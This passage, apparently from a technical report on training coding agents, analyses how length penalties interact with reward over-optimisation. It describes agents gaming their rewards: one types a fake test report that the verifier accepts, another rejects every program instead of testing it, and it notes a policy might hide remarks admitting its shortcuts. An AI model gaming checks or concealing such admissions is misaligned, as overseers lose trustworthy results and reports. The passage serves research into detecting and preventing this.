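### Over-optimisation with length under control

An older experiment tested the claim about performance more directly, although not on agents. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train a model directly on pairs of ranked answers without first fitting a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then measured how often GPT-4 judged each model's summary to be better than the one in the dataset.

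The models over-optimised even though they had no separate reward model to exploit. As they moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, much like the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment. When the constraint on KL divergence was loose, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

Rafailov and colleagues then added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its length-adjusted win rates were higher than the uncorrected model's. But performance still rose and then fell as KL grew, and they conclude that the correction did not relieve over-optimisation and might make it worse. At small KL distances, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

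Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely a model's learned preferences followed length. The link was strongest in the smallest model and in models that had to stay close to their starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, and length is one of the simplest. If that is right, larger models trained for longer should find more errors that have little to do with length, and a length penalty would address less of the problem. This hypothesis comes from small models, and none of the experiments involved tools, turns or a test-based reward.

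### Errors that do not grow with length

Whether a penalty reduces over-optimisation depends on how the proxy's errors relate to length. Let the proxy reward be G + E, where G is the true reward and E is the error, and subtract a penalty of λ per token from a trajectory of length L. Suppose also that each update makes a trajectory more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The relation from Soubki and colleagues then gives

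change in average G = η [Var(G) + Cov(G, E) − λ Cov(G, L)]

change in average E = η [Var(E) + Cov(G, E) − λ Cov(E, L)]

where η is the size of the update. The penalty affects the error only through Cov(E, L), the covariance between error and length. If longer trajectories tend to have larger errors, the penalty slows the growth of the error. If the two are unrelated, it does nothing about the error in that update, and if the errors are concentrated in short trajectories, it makes them grow faster. The last term for G is the price in performance, which is positive whenever longer trajectories tend to be better.

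The hand-typed report in the Java task shows how a length penalty can favour cheating. The penalty in this example is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, and the advantages in the table are not divided by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Tokens | Verifier | True reward | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both bugs | 12,000 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Repairs both bugs and checks them twice | 24,000 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.14 |
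| Types the report by hand | 3,000 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Fails | 14,000 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.76 |

The penalty makes the fake report the most strongly reinforced attempt in the group, whereas without it training reinforces the fake as strongly as the repairs. Applying the penalty only to successful attempts would not help, because the verifier counts the fake as a success. If the group had no failed attempt and the code divided by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +1.16 for the fake, +0.12 for the plain repair and −1.28 for the repair the agent had checked twice.

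In a diagnostic experiment by Deng and colleagues, over-optimisation made the agent use its tools less. They rewarded the agent only for correctly accepting or rejecting programs. Because 85% of the training programs were incorrect, the agent could score 0.85 on average by rejecting everything. Training reward rose, but accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Average tool calls per trajectory fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of trajectories with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%.

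A developer watching for rising turn counts would have seen nothing wrong in this run. A length penalty would probably have sped up the decline. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts reject an incorrect program, eight by guessing after 2,000 tokens and four after running tests for about 20,000 tokens. The penalty from the main experiment would then apply to three of the four attempts that tested the program.

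Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by changing what they rewarded. Under the new scheme, rejecting every program without supplying an input would receive a reward of about 0.04 on average, so guessing was no longer worthwhile. Trajectories that tested the program could now receive the highest rewards.

The same reasoning gives a rough guide to other faults:

| Fault in the reward | Trajectories that exploit it | Likely effect of a length penalty |
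|---|---|---|
| A judge model prefers longer answers | Longer | Reduces the exploit |
| Repeated attempts sometimes pass a weak check by luck | Longer | Reduces the exploit |
| An explanation earns more by citing every feature | About as long as before | Little effect |
| Tests accept an answer typed in by hand | Shorter | Favours the exploit |
| One verdict is usually right | Shorter | Favours the exploit |

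A real exploit may not fit into one row. An agent might use thousands of tokens to find a way to exploit a test early in training, but only a few hundred once it has learned how. A length penalty would discourage the search at first, but later favour the exploit over doing the task properly.

### When the length curve stops being a warning

A penalty also makes length less useful for diagnosis, because it directly pushes the policy to keep responses short, whatever happens to the quality of its work. In Deng and colleagues' run with the constant penalty, responses continued to shorten and timeouts almost vanished while hack success fell, so the run would have seemed to be improving to anyone who looked only at length and timeouts.

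A length penalty would make the hypothetical run that gained reward mainly through weak tests look much healthier without necessarily fixing the problem. Its trajectories might fall from 30,000 tokens back to 15,000, and its truncation rate might fall too. But all 87 false passes per 1,000 attempts could remain, because none of them depended on the extra turns.

Shorter reasoning may also be harder to check. Ivison and colleagues' agent called its own shortcut cheating. Remarks like that help a reader find reward hacking, but they don't increase a test-based reward. If training penalises every token, a policy can reduce the penalty by leaving out such remarks while still taking the shortcut. It might instead drop only repetition, which would make the reasoning easier to read, so the effect has to be measured.

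Explanations can remain informative after training with a length penalty. Deng and colleagues' agent had to explain its verdicts, and it lost 0.05 reward if an explanation exceeded 1,000 tokens. Three competitive programmers examined 400 of the final agent's explanations and judged 83% of them correct. Of the 163 that correctly identified a bug, 82% pointed to its location in the code. However, the programmers did not examine explanations from an agent trained without the penalty, and the explanations the agent submitted may differ from the reasoning behind its decisions.

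A developer can test whether a penalty prevents over-optimisation by continuing training from one checkpoint with and without it, as Deng and colleagues did, and then regrading the passing attempts from both runs with stronger tests. If the penalty works, the stronger tests should reject a smaller share of the passes from the run that used it. If those shares were 10% and 15%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 700 passing attempts from each run, assuming the attempts are independent. At a pass rate of 46%, each run would need roughly 1,500 attempts in total. The developer should also compare how many tasks each agent actually solves, because a penalty that makes the agent give up early could reduce both false passes and genuine solutions.
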